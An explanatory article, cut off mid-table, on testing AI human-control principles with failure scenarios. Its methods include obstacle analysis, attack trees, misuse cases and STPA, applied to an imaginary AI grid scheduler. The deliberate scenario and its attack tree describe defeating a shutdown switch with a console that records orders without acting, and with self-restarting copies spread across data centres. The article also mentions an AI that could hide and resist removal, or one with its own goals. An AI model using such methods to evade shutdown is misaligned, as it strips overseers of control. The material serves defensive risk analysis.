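# Failure scenarios for AI governance principles: deliberate and accidental harm

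## What does it mean to test a governance principle with a failure scenario?

A governance principle for artificial intelligence is a stated rule about how people may build or use AI systems. One such rule is that developers should answer for what their systems do, and another is that people should be able to stop a system that misbehaves. Governments, companies and international bodies have published many of these rules over the past decade, most only a sentence or two long. A failure scenario is a step-by-step account of how such a rule breaks down and how harm follows.

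Testing a principle with failure scenarios means writing step-by-step accounts of how it could fail before anything has gone wrong, then asking at each step whether the rule and its enforcement would have prevented the next one. Nuclear and aviation engineers have long worked in a similar way. The scenarios are broadly either deliberate, where an actor intends the harm or at least intends to break the principle, or accidental, where the principle is broken without anyone intending it.

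### Some principles of human control

Human control is a good test case because researchers and governments have repeatedly endorsed it in quite different words. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar in California that produced 23 principles for AI. *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), an article for the institute, opens with the one on control: "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", for ends that humans have chosen.

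In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. It is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it are expected to do their best to carry it out. Under a clause that ministers added in 2024, mechanisms should exist, as appropriate, so that AI systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways "can be overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed".

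The presidents of the United States and China discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the two sides described the result differently. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported that Xi Jinping called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It attributed those words to Xi alone and reported nothing from Donald Trump on AI. Trump told journalists that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) noted that he gave no details. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' positions and reported Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

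### From a sentence to a checkable condition

Nobody can work out how a principle fails until they can tell a failure from a success, so the principle first has to be restated as a condition that an outsider could check. A text that has to win over many people with different views probably still needs some vagueness. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Gizmodo that he hoped people would interpret another of the Asilomar principles, on "beneficial intelligence", in many ways.

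The American account of the Shenzhen talks shows how much the wording matters. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne, contains three versions of the understanding on military AI, all from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent after he returned home. One is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, another is that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and the third is that no major operation should start without a human being involved.

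Suppose an AI system picks the targets for a small drone raid and no officer looks at the list. That breaks the rule about any military decision but neither rule about major operations. If an officer instead approves a large missile strike eight seconds after the system proposes it, a human was involved, so the rule about starting an operation holds. Whether the system acted autonomously depends on how much the officer could review in eight seconds. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Until they do, it is hard to say which of these events would violate it.

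Two years earlier, Xi and Joe Biden had settled on a much narrower subject. In The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), Jake Sullivan, then the US National Security Advisor, spoke of "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That wording covers a single decision that very few people in either country have the authority to make, so one can at least ask who gives the order and whether a machine could give it instead. But it is not yet a full condition, because a president with six minutes to respond to an AI-generated warning of an attack may control the decision only on paper.

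The OECD clause is more specific about what people must be able to do, namely override a system, repair it or take it out of service. It leaves open who must be able to do so, how fast, and who judges whether action is "needed". A usable condition names the people who hold the power, the actions open to them, the time they have, the circumstances in which the power must work and the damage that using it may cause. A clever actor can satisfy a narrow condition and still defeat its purpose, so it makes sense to keep the original sentence alongside the condition and to revise the condition whenever a scenario exposes such a loophole.

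### Hazards, harms and risk models

The vocabulary for describing failure scenarios comes from safety engineering. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses "hazard" for the source of a risk and "harm" for the adverse outcome that results. If a worn brake cable snaps and a cyclist breaks a leg, the cable is the hazard and the broken leg is the harm. AI developers mostly measure hazards. A high score on a hacking test indicates that a model could contribute to an attack, but someone must still want to attack, choose a target and get past its defences. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk estimate, and object when developers offer little else.

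A failure scenario connects a hazard to a harm through a breach of the principle. Breach and harm can also occur separately. A country might spend ten years running an AI system that nobody can switch off and suffer no harm from it. People with perfect control over a system might also order it to do something disastrous. The principle of human control would then have held, and some other principle would have failed. A scenario therefore needs to include both the breach, to test the principle, and the resulting harm, to show why the breach matters.

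A risk model combines a failure scenario with estimates of how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Touzet and colleagues call for both. Estimates alone cannot give a comprehensive picture of the risk, but a decision-maker needs them to weigh one danger against another, or against the cost of preventing it.

A threat model, in the narrow sense, is a risk model that includes an adversary, such as a criminal group that intends the harm. Many people who write about AI use the term for any risk model. This can mislead specialists in computer security, who have long used "threat modelling" for work on attackers and their methods and may assume that accidents are out of scope. The broader term, "risk model", avoids the problem. European regulators chose it too. Touzet and colleagues note that the voluntary code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which includes the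 European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calls for "systemic risk modeling".

The classic way to set out a risk model goes back to Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, two American risk analysts who in 1981 broke risk down into three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? What would be the result? The answers for one scenario form a triplet, and the risk as a whole is the list of all the triplets:

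R = {⟨s₁, p₁, x₁⟩, ⟨s₂, p₂, x₂⟩, …, ⟨sₙ, pₙ, xₙ⟩}

Here each s is a scenario, p is its likelihood and x is the resulting harm. Several official definitions keep only the likelihood and the harm. Touzet and colleagues quote one from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many product-safety standards, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The European Commission chapter uses a similar definition from the EU's AI Act.

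When testing a principle, the most important part of a risk is the scenario, meaning how the harm comes about. Suppose that one fault on a power network has a one-in-ten chance each year of cutting off 10,000 households for an hour, and another has a one-in-10,000 chance of cutting off ten million households for an hour. Multiplying likelihood by size gives 1,000 household-hours a year for each. Yet the small fault may come from an old transformer, which the company can replace, and the large one from a change in who is able to shut down the control software. Nobody can tell from the 1,000 household-hours whether anyone broke a principle.

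### An AI system that runs the power grid

In an imaginary country, the grid company has handed its scheduling to an AI system. Supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment, so someone has to decide, a day ahead and then minute by minute, which power stations run and how hard, when the large batteries charge and, in an emergency, which districts lose power. Engineers used to make these decisions with the help of conventional software, but now they watch the AI system make them. The country has adopted the principle that people can direct, correct and shut down the system, which is close to the OECD's clause on overriding, repairing and decommissioning.

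A checkable version might require that, at any hour, the control room and the national regulator can each replace any instruction the system has issued, change the objectives it schedules for, and take it out of service within fifteen minutes. Engineers must then be able to keep at least 95% of households supplied for as long as it stays off. The figures are arbitrary, but an inspector could hold a drill to see whether the condition is met. The supply requirement reflects the word "safely" in the OECD text, since an off switch gives very little control if nobody dares to use it.

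The OECD also asks for safeguards (measures that make harm less likely or less severe) against "intentional misuse, or unintentional misuse", either of which could cause the grid to fail.

In the deliberate case, the energy ministry orders a scheduler that no regulator can switch off. Its officials have lost two court cases over earlier projects, and they do not want a judge, a regulator or the next government to be able to halt this one. They write a contract under which only the ministry can shut the scheduler down. The contractor, a capable actor with the skill and resources to do this, spreads copies of the scheduler over several data centres and sets them to restart one another. It gives the regulator a console that records shutdown orders but does not carry them out. Nobody finds out for three years, because the regulator has no reason to use the console. Then a province refuses to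 collect a new energy tax, and the ministry uses the scheduler to ration the province's electricity through January. The regulator orders a shutdown, but the rationing continues, and the province's hospitals run on diesel generators until they run out of fuel.

On the accidental route, nobody intends harm, and the aim is only cheaper electricity. In the first year, engineers check every schedule the system produces and overrule it once or twice a week. By the third year they hardly ever overrule it and are usually wrong when they do, so the company cuts the night shift. Gizmodo's report on the Asilomar principles said that the better AI becomes at a task, the more inclined people are to offload the task to it. Training in manual scheduling ends in year five. The company scraps the old control desks because nobody makes spare parts for them any longer. Meanwhile, households install four million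 batteries and car chargers, which the system coordinates easily but no human team could. In year nine, a faulty update makes the system underestimate demand in cold weather, and it begins to overload the main lines. The regulator orders a shutdown, and this time the switch works. The chief engineer explains that only two people on the staff have ever balanced the grid by hand, and that a shutdown would black out the whole country within the hour. The regulator withdraws the order, and the overloaded lines start to fail one after another.

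Both routes break the checkable condition, but at different points. The ministry took away the regulator's power to shut the system down, while the grid company left that power in place but lost the ability to cope with a shutdown. An inspector who tried the regulator's switch without warning would expose the ministry's scheme, but would find nothing wrong at the company unless the test lasted long enough that the engineers had to run the grid themselves. If the inspector announced the visit, the test might not expose the ministry's scheme either.

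Both stories are also easy to invent, which is a reason for some suspicion. Is there a way to find such scenarios that depends less on the writer's imagination, and how would anyone know when to stop looking? The ministry needed money, secrecy and a willing contractor. Could a weaker actor have managed it, or could an AI system with its own goals play the ministry's part? The officials meant to put the scheduler beyond the regulator's reach, but they may truthfully say that they weren't thinking of rationing anyone's electricity when they signed the contract. Did they intend the harm? It is also unclear how to judge a grid company manager who, in year six, read a warning about lost skills and filed it.

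Do real failures look more like the ministry's plan or the company's slow neglect, and can anyone put a defensible probability on either? If the country can afford only one new safeguard this year, should it buy the regulator a switch that the ministry cannot disable, or pay engineers to run the grid by hand one weekend every winter?

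## How is a principle turned into scenarios of its failure?

The stories of the ministry and the grid company start with a motive or a saving and end with people without electricity. Most of the systematic methods work backwards. The analyst assumes that the principle has failed and works out what could have caused the failure. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviewed techniques that AI developers could borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other industries, and recommended both forward and backward techniques. Backward reasoning suits testing a principle because the principle defines the failure that the analyst starts from.

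### Negating the goal

The most exact version of backward reasoning comes from software engineering, where first drafts of requirements tend to be too optimistic. The specification for an ambulance service may require a vehicle to arrive within eleven minutes, and its writers forget that crews get lost. In 2000 van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, set out a procedure for finding what such writers forget. It needs a goal, G, and a set of domain facts, Dom, which hold in the world whatever the software does. Domain facts include physical laws, regulations and the fixed habits of an organisation. A statement O is an obstacle to G if it meets two conditions:

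{O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G

Dom ⊭ ¬O

The sign ⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail" and ¬ means "not". Under the first condition, the goal fails if O happens and the domain facts hold. Under the second, the domain facts do not rule O out, so impossible disasters are excluded. For example, a surge of solar power at midnight would break the goal by overwhelming engineers who were running the grid by hand, but it fails the second condition because solar panels produce nothing at midnight.

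The checkable condition for the grid bundles several goals together. Van Lamsweerde and Letier advise splitting such a bundle until each goal is the job of a single agent, since broad goals produce broad obstacles. Stopping on the regulator's order is the scheduler's job, and keeping 95% of households supplied while it is off is the engineers'. Taking the engineers' part as G, the derivation goes like this:

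1. Negate the goal. G has to hold at all times, so one bad night is enough to break it. At some moment the scheduler is off and fewer than 95% of households have power.
2. Find conditions that the goal cannot do without. The engineers might name three: six people on shift who can balance the grid manually, desks from which they can instruct the power stations, and few enough batteries and car chargers for people to coordinate.
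3. Replace the failure in step 1 with the absence of one of these conditions. Each replacement gives a candidate obstacle, for example that the scheduler is off and only two people on shift can balance the grid.

The analyst checks each candidate against the domain facts and then repeats the procedure on the result. If only two people are available, for example, the analyst asks why. The company may have cut the night shift or ended the training, or half the staff may have flu. These questions produce most of the story of the company's decline, so the analyst needs a good understanding of what manual operation requires rather than a talent for inventing plots. The list of domain facts can start short because the analyst can get more conditions from experts along the way.

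Van Lamsweerde and Letier also supply ready-made patterns, which they checked with verification software. One applies when a goal requires an intermediate step. For example, a shutdown order must reach the scheduler to have any effect, so the shutdown fails either because the order never arrives or because it arrives and the scheduler keeps running. These two cases cover every possibility and do not overlap. Another covers conditions that have to last. For example, the scheduler might stop as ordered, but a second copy might restart it ten minutes later.

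People with less time can use checklists of possible failures. For example, whoever is responsible for a goal may lack information, receive it too late or believe something false, perhaps because it is out of date or because they have confused two similar things. Pilots misunderstanding what the cockpit software was doing has contributed to a significant number of critical incidents. Similarly, a grid engineer could think the scheduler is off when it is on standby. Checklists are easier to use than the formal derivation but less accurate, and they cannot guarantee a complete list of failures.

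The formal version does include a test of completeness, and so offers some answer to the question of when to stop looking:

{¬O₁, ¬O₂, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom} ⊨ G

A list of obstacles is complete if the goal must hold whenever none of them occurs and the domain facts hold. Van Lamsweerde and Letier give an example based on a real aircraft incident. The software is supposed to enable reverse thrust when the aircraft is moving along the runway, which it detects by checking whether the wheels are turning. The wheels may fail to turn because they are not out, something blocks them, or the aircraft is sliding on a film of water. This list is complete if wheels that are out, unblocked and not sliding always turn. Analysts can stop looking for obstacles only if they accept this as a domain fact.

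The same test exposes a gap in the grid analysis. Even with six trained engineers on shift, working desks and few batteries, fewer than 95% of households might have power if the forecast of demand comes from the scheduler and disappears when the scheduler goes off. The missing forecast is a fourth obstacle, which the analyst finds by trying to prove that the list of three was complete. The proof relies on what people believe about the domain, so if everyone wrongly believes that six engineers with working desks can always cope, the list will pass the test and still be too short. Van Lamsweerde and Letier would search exhaustively where safety or security is at stake, and elsewhere stop once the remaining obstacles look acceptable.

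They tried the method on the computer system that dispatched London's ambulances and failed twice in October and November 1992. They reconstructed the system's goals from the official inquiry report, derived obstacles to those goals, and compared the obstacles with what had happened. The obstacles covered the problems that occurred and many that did not. One chain led from a late ambulance back to an ambulance going the wrong way, a lost crew, and a crew in unfamiliar territory. The service had originally sent ambulances only to incidents in their own part of the city. The failed system dropped this rule, and its successor restored it.

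This is encouraging, but the analysts already knew what had gone wrong, and they took the goals from a report about the failures. Their exercise shows that the derivation can identify real failures, though it is much less clear whether a team working in 1991 would have identified them.

### Adding an opponent

Van Lamsweerde (2004), in *Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models*, argued that obstacle analysis is too limited for dealing with attackers because it doesn't include anyone who wants the goal to fail. Analysts working on a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground might overlook the possibility of several planes crashing into adjacent buildings at almost the same time, or dismiss it as extremely unlikely. That possibility looks quite different once the analysis includes terrorists who want to destroy symbols of economic power.

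Van Lamsweerde's solution was to keep the derivation and add someone who wants ¬G. An anti-goal is a goal of the attacker's, such as the failure of a shutdown. The procedure has six steps, which intertwine in practice. Here they are for the ministry:

1. Negate the goal. The regulator orders a shutdown and the scheduler keeps running.
2. Ask who would benefit. The ministry would, but so might a contractor who earns money for every hour of operation, or a power company whose plants the scheduler favours.
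3. Ask why they would want it, and keep asking. The ministry wants nobody outside it to be able to halt the project. It could also achieve that by changing the law, by appointing a docile regulator, or by letting the engineers' skills lapse until nobody dares to order a shutdown.
4. Ask how they would do it, until each branch ends in something the attacker can do or a weakness in the target. The ministry can write the contract. The weakness is that the regulator's console confirms its own success and nobody checks it.
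5. Work out what the attacker can observe and control. The ministry controls the contract and the data centres but has no staff at the substations.
6. Match each action to an ability. Spreading copies of the scheduler over several data centres takes programming skill, which the contractor has.

Obstacle analysis covers the accidental route to failure, and anti-goal analysis covers the deliberate one. Both begin with ¬G and draw on the same domain facts. For accidental harm, the analyst only has to establish which obstacles can occur, but deliberate harm involves someone choosing among them, so the analyst also has to know what that person wants, knows and can do. The same obstacle can appear on both routes. Manual skills lapsed at the grid company because training cost money. Step 3 shows that a ministry could also let them lapse on purpose, and an inspector could not tell from the scrapped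 control desks which had happened.

The derivation can produce attacks that are not obvious. In van Lamsweerde's main example, a thief wants an account number and the matching PIN for an online bank. The familiar attack is to try many PINs on one account, which banks stop by allowing perhaps three attempts. Because the link between accounts and PINs can be followed in either direction, the derivation also produces the reverse attack, in which the thief tries one PIN on many accounts. A limit of three attempts per account does not prevent this. Security researchers had already reported the reverse attack, so the method again recovered something known.

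In 2004 the evidence for anti-goals came from four case studies, compared with more than 25 industrial projects for the parent method. Van Lamsweerde also left open when the cycle of requirement, attack and countermeasure ends. If the regulator gets a second switch, the ministry will look for a way around it, and the analysis has to start again.

### Misuse cases

Misuse cases are simpler than temporal logic, which is a lot to expect of a regulator's staff. Sindre and Opdahl (2000) proposed them in *Eliciting Security Requirements by Misuse Cases* and developed a template for them in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*. Software developers often describe a system through use cases, which are short accounts of someone using it to get something done. A misuse case is a sequence of actions that ends in loss for the organisation or for someone with a stake in the system. The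 person who starts it is called a mis-actor.

The analyst starts with the system's ordinary uses, since "if there is nothing to use, there is nothing to misuse". The analyst then adds the most likely mis-actors, meaning those who might misuse the system, and looks for ordinary functions they could exploit, because many threats work largely through a system's normal functions.

A misuse case for the grid, called "Ration a province", would use the scheduler's ordinary emergency rationing, so the ministry would not need to hack anything. In the template, the trigger is the province's refusal to collect the tax. The precondition is that the scheduler can cut off districts by name, and the assumption is that nobody outside the ministry reviews the list. The basic path starts with a false declaration of emergency and ends with rationing throughout January. Under "misuser profile", the analyst might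 write "senior official, lawful access, no technical skill".

The template also has a field for points where someone could prevent or detect the misuse. Breaking a precondition or an assumption blocks the misuse, so those fields suggest defences too. But Sindre and Opdahl advise against choosing a defence at this stage. The requirement is that the misuse must not happen, and the designers decide how to prevent it.

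They also note that some misuse can be accidental. A clerk might enter the wrong province code during a real emergency, and the hospitals would lose power just as they would if the misuse were deliberate.

### Losses and unsafe control actions

At the grid company, the regulator's switch worked and the engineers did what company policy required. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the American engineer Nancy Leveson developed, is especially suited to accidents like this, in which people and equipment mostly do as they should. It treats safety as a problem of control, meaning who gives instructions to whom and based on what information.

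The analyst first lists the unacceptable losses and the states of the system that could lead to them. For the grid, the losses might be deaths from lack of power and the loss of human control over the scheduler. A dangerous state would be a running scheduler that nobody can safely stop. The analyst then draws a diagram of control, in which the regulator instructs the company, the control room instructs the scheduler, and the scheduler instructs power stations and batteries, while reports travel back up.

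In the third step the analyst takes each instruction in turn and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the regulator's shutdown order, they are:

- The order is missing: the scheduler is overloading the main lines and nobody tries to stop it.
- The order itself does harm: the regulator shuts the scheduler down when only two people can balance the grid.
- The timing is wrong: the order arrives after the first lines have failed.
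- The duration is wrong: the regulator lifts the order before anyone has found the faulty update.

The last step is to explain why a sensible person would act this way. Suppose the company reported to the regulator how often its engineers overruled the scheduler. The number fell every year, which seemed to show that the scheduler was improving, but it fell partly because the engineers were getting worse at overseeing it. The regulator therefore ordered a shutdown without knowing what the shutdown would do. An obstacle analysis could have reached the same explanation, but only if someone had included the reporting arrangements among the domain facts.

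Koessler and Schuett value STPA for its attention to controls and its view of the whole system, though they endorse it less strongly than scenario analysis. They suspect that fault trees and event trees are too simple on their own to give much insight into catastrophic risks from AI, because those risks depend on economic and political interactions as well as broken components.

### Fault trees and attack trees

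A tree is a compact way to write down a backward derivation. The breach or accident goes at the top, with its possible causes underneath. "AND" means that all the causes directly below are necessary, and "OR" means that any one of them is enough. A small fault tree for the grid company could look like this:

- The scheduler goes on overloading the lines after a shutdown order (AND)
  - The scheduler underestimates demand (OR)
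    - The company installs a faulty update
    - The weather data stop arriving
  - The regulator withdraws the order because the engineers could not cope (OR)
    - Too few people can balance the grid by hand
    - The company has scrapped the control desks
    - There are too many batteries and chargers for people to coordinate

The ministry's attack tree has the attacker's aim at the top:

- Keep the scheduler running against the regulator's order (OR)
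  - Stop the order from reaching the scheduler (AND)
    - Supply a console that only records orders
    - Give the regulator no reason to test it
  - Defeat the order after it arrives (AND)
    - Run copies in several data centres
    - Set the copies to restart one another
  - Deter the regulator from giving the order (OR)
    - Let the engineers' skills lapse
    - Appoint a loyal regulator

The lowest entries in the fault tree are events and conditions, while those in the attack tree are mostly people's actions. Engineers can assign a probability to each entry in a fault tree and combine the probabilities. Doing the same with an attack tree gives misleading results, because an attacker can choose whichever branch the defenders have neglected.

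The "AND" at the top of the fault tree means that the company could prevent the accident just by catching faulty updates. But people would still be unable to shut the scheduler down safely, so the principle would remain broken. A tree with harm at the top can therefore make a safeguard look sufficient when it leaves the breach in place. To test a principle, it is better to draw a separate tree with the breach at the top. Obstacle trees already have this form, since they start from a negated goal.

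Lapsed skills appear in both trees, which is a reason to use a single tree for both routes. Kumar and Stoelinga have combined fault trees with attack trees, and *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis* lists their work among several joint approaches to safety and security.

Large organisations often use attack trees to analyse threats to their systems. Sonderen (2019) pointed out in *A Manual for Attack Trees* that designing one takes detailed knowledge of both the technique and the system. In *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting*, Karpati, Redda and colleagues (2014) had practitioners try both techniques at their workplaces. As in two earlier experiments with students, attack trees tended to help people find more threats. Misuse cases tended to bring out threats from earlier stages of development, and the experimenters recommended using the two together.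 Two of the four experimenters had invented misuse cases, which makes the result favouring attack trees more believable. But a longer list of threats is not necessarily better. The ministry's decisive move was a contract clause written before there was any software to attack, and misuse cases seem useful for finding that sort of early threat.

### Working in groups

A patient analyst could use any of these methods alone. Others have tried to find scenarios by bringing together people with different expertise and having them work against each other.

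The best-known early example for AI was "Envisioning and Addressing Adverse AI Outcomes", an event held at Arizona State University on 24–26 February 2017. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the physicist Lawrence Krauss and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn organised it. About 40 scientists, security experts and policy specialists took part, according to *Scientists gather to plot AI doomsday scenarios* (2017), a Bloomberg report published by TechCentral. Each had to submit beforehand a worst-case scenario set five to 25 years ahead and based on technology that existed or seemed possible. The people behind the winning entries led the panels, in which a red team of about four experts attacked and a blue team of similar size defended.

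One panel considered a cyberweapon that could hide and resist every attempt to remove it. The blue team argued that an AI capable of this would need so much computing power and communication that defenders would notice it. The red team replied that the attackers could hide the activity, for example by getting innocent people to play an addictive video game. John Launchbury, an official at the US defence research agency DARPA, thought the blue team had not done well. In another panel, on stock market manipulation, the defenders proposed to recognise attackers by comparing them with a database of known hacks. Michael Wellman, the computer scientist who devised the scenario, thought this could be useful in finance.

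Two people from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge took part and chaired sessions. CSER reported "numerous actionable take-home messages", including further work on the overlap between AI safety and computer security, and possible new regulation of automated finance and healthcare. These are research topics more than finished scenarios. A weekend with several panels probably does not leave time to check every step of a scenario.

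Threatcasting is a more structured exercise, which the futurist Brian David Johnson developed and later ran with Arizona State University and the US Army's cyber institute. Experts first brief the participants. Small groups then describe a specific person in a specific place facing a threat about ten years from now. They work backwards to the present, listing what organisations could do to prevent the threat and which signs would show that it was coming. A group working on the grid might choose the night supervisor in January of year nine, on the phone with the regulator. An early sign might be that staff have stopped taking the manual scheduling course.

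In a role-playing game, several players create the story together. In Intelligence Rising, a game about the future of AI, players act for governments and technology companies, and each team's moves change the situation for the others. For the grid, one person could play the ministry and others the regulator, the contractor, the company and the province. The person playing the regulator might realize that testing the console is risky, because a failed test just before a budget hearing would be embarrassing. An analyst working alone could easily assume that regulators test their switches. However, a single game follows only one path, and different players may produce a different one.

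Groups are good at supplying facts that no analyst had thought to write down. In the video game example, that fact was that attackers can hide computation behind ordinary entertainment. A formal derivation could have used this fact but could not have produced it. A live opponent also keeps defenders from stopping at their first answer.

Derivation is better than a workshop at finding dull failures. In Arizona, participants competed to have their nightmare scenarios chosen, and a discontinued training course would probably not have won. Yet the loss of that course is essential to the accidental route on the grid, and the questions in an obstacle analysis lead directly to it. A derivation also leaves a record, so a critic can dispute one domain fact without rejecting the whole scenario, and it includes a test of completeness, which a workshop lacks. It seems sensible to hold the workshop early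 to collect domain facts, and to give the finished list of obstacles to a red team afterwards.

### From the first failure to lost recovery

A scenario about the end of civilisation can start with a well-researched software fault and end in human extinction with little evidence for the later steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) addresses this problem by separating four things that need explaining: the initiating failure, its spread, the failure of the barrier that should have stopped it, and the loss of any realistic chance of recovery. Good evidence for one does not automatically support the others. Despite its subtitle, *A Failure-Mode Analysis of Civilizational Risk*, the paper is a conceptual analysis, not a standard engineering failure-mode analysis, and it does not estimate the probability of extinction.

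The four headings are useful for much smaller disasters too. They look like this for the grid:

| What needs explaining | The company's neglect | The ministry's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating failure | A faulty update underestimates demand in cold weather | Officials use emergency rationing against a province |
| Spread | Each line that fails pushes its load onto the others | Hospitals lose mains power and then run out of diesel |
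| Failed barrier | The regulator withdraws the order for fear of a national blackout | The console records the order and does nothing |
| Lost recovery | Only two people can balance the grid by hand | No explanation yet |

The gap in the last row is a weakness in the ministry's story. The ministry has no staff at the substations, and nothing explains why the grid company's engineers don't drive there and reconnect the hospitals by hand. The contractor may have changed the equipment so that it accepts instructions only from the scheduler, or the engineers may be afraid of prosecution. Without some such obstacle, the rationing would probably end within days. But each obstacle added makes the scheme harder to carry out and gives an investigator something else to find.

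The company's story explains why recovery would be slow, but not why the loss would be permanent, since neighbouring countries could send engineers to restore power. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on this difference. They define an existential outcome as extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human influence over the future, and failure to recover by some date is not enough to establish any of these. The grid scenarios fall far short of that definition, but they still test the principle of human control.

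Sienicki and Sienicki's discussion of spread raises a further difficulty for the grid. Communications need electricity, and repair crews need communications to restore electricity, so one failure can prolong the other. Safeguards that look separate may also depend on the same thing. If the regulator's shutdown line and the engineers' phones use one network, and its masts have batteries for four hours, a longer power cut disables both safeguards. Sienicki and Sienicki also recognise that an organisation can have the authority to switch a system off but no workable alternative to it, which is the grid company's position in year nine.

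A finished scenario should therefore contain at least the following:

- the checkable condition, and the step at which someone or something breaks it;
- the people, organisations and AI systems involved, with what each knows and can do, and what each wants or is trying to achieve;
- the domain fact that carries the story from each step to the next;
- every barrier that stands in the way, and the reason it fails;
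- the harm, including who suffers it, for how long, and why nobody puts things right sooner.

Accidental scenarios need the second item as much as deliberate ones do. The shutdown order is so dangerous because the regulator does not know about the two remaining engineers.

The steps also have to be specific enough for someone to estimate their probability. Touzet and colleagues recommend designing scenarios to be quantified from the start and making the links between steps explicit. A step such as "Oversight gradually erodes" is hard to estimate because it is so vague. Someone who knows the company could put a probability on "The company ends training in manual scheduling by year five", and an inspector could later check whether it happened.

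## Who is the capable actor, and how capable must it be?

The energy ministry's scheme works only because of who carries it out. A tax protester with a laptop would have failed at the first step. A scenario therefore has to describe its actor as carefully as its mechanism, covering at least skill, money, time, access and motive.

The steps of the scenario set a minimum for everything except motive. If step i needs skill kᵢ and costs mᵢ, the actor's skill k and money m must satisfy

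k ≥ max(k₁, k₂, …, kₙ) and m ≥ m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ

An actor needs enough skill for the hardest step, and enough money and time for all the steps combined, though steps that overlap take less time. Each kind of access must be obtained separately, since authority over a contract does not give entry to a substation. Partners can pool what they have, which is how the ministry got its programming skill, but every partner is one more person who might talk.

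Access can also substitute for skill and money. An outsider who wanted an unstoppable scheduler would have to break into the grid company's network, alter the software unnoticed and fake the regulator's console. The ministry got the same result with a contract clause. A much weaker actor in the right job could have managed part of the scheme. For instance, an engineer at the contractor could have built a console that records orders without carrying them out. Keeping copies in several data centres would be harder, because somebody has to pay for them every month.

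### Capability without bad intent

Motive is the hardest heading to fill in. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, note that a user's intent is often difficult to discern and may shift over time. They therefore consider the user's ability as well. Separating the two gives four kinds of actor:

| | Intends the harm or the breach | Intends neither |
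|---|---|---|
| **High capability** | The energy ministry with its contractor; a foreign intelligence agency | A leading AI laboratory that misjudges its own model; the grid company |
| **Low capability** | A teenager attacking the control room with borrowed hacking tools | A clerk who enters the wrong province code |

The table's capable actors should include highly skilled, well-meaning laboratories as well as malicious actors. A laboratory can lose control of a national scheduler it built only if it had the skill to build one. More skill makes a deliberate attack more likely to succeed. It has a mixed effect on accidents, because skilled people make fewer mistakes but make them with more powerful systems.

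François and colleagues also distinguish the builder's intent from the user's. A system designed to do harm is like a weapon, while a general-purpose system is more like a hammer, which a user can hurt someone with deliberately or by accident. They complain that the debate about open models has concentrated on malicious builders and users. In their view, casual abuse, inappropriate deployment and well-intentioned developers account for many of the most pressing risks. The group favours openness and did not count cases, but its judgement is a good reason to fill in the right-hand column before the left. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's taxonomy of AI risks divides the left-hand column further, into weaponisation by criminals and by states.

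### Choosing an attacker to plan for

No one can protect a nuclear plant against every conceivable attacker, so regulators decide in advance which ones it must withstand. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the term "design basis threat" for a description of the characteristics of insiders and outsiders who might steal nuclear material or sabotage a plant. The operator designs and tests the plant's protection against these attackers.

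Under the IAEA's guidance, government agencies first assess who might attack and how, using intelligence that a power company does not have. They then specify what the operator must be able to stop, such as a certain number of people with certain weapons, vehicles and inside help. The state is mainly responsible for dealing with anything worse. American rules explicitly do not require reactor designs to withstand attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person".

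This lets a drill test whether the plant is secure, and it settles who pays for what. But attackers can become more capable than the specification assumes. American regulators had to strengthen their specification after the attacks of September 2001.

The European Commission's code for developers of the most advanced models contains something similar. This part of the code mainly addresses theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because a thief who has them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Each developer that signs the code sets a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must include "non-state external threats", which the code defines as operations roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to EUR 1 million. These attackers start with major attack infrastructure but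 no access to the target.

Unlike a nuclear operator, the developer writes most of this specification itself. The code sets a minimum, which includes hostile states only if the developer counts them among "other expected threat actors". Anthropic's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covered criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees, but covered state-sponsored programmes only where they used broad, untargeted techniques. The reviewers wanted a numerical threshold for how well Anthropic's containment measures must perform.

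The code's figures closely match the middle level of a scale that RAND, an American research organisation, published in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The code mentions that report as relevant guidance. Its five levels are:

| Level | Comparable team | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
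| 2 | One broadly capable security specialist | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack tools, no access |
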